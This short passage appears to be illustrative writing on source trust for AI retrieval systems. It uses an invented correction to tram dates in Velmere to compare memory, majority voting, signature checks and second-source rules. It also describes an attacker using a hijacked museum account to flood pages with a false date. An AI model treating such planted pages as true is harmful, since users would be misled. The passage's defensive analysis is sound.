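Suppose the transport museum finds an old timetable showing that Velmere's trams started in 1903, and publishes a correction. A model that remembers 1904 might reject the new page, and a majority vote would reject it because four older pages give 1904. A signature check would accept the correction because it came from the museum, but it would also accept a false page from someone who had broken into the museum's account.

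Requiring a second source would make that break-in less useful, but it would also delay the genuine correction until another source confirmed it. The system would have to count sources instead of pages, because an attacker with access to the museum's website could publish three pages giving 1921 to create a false majority.
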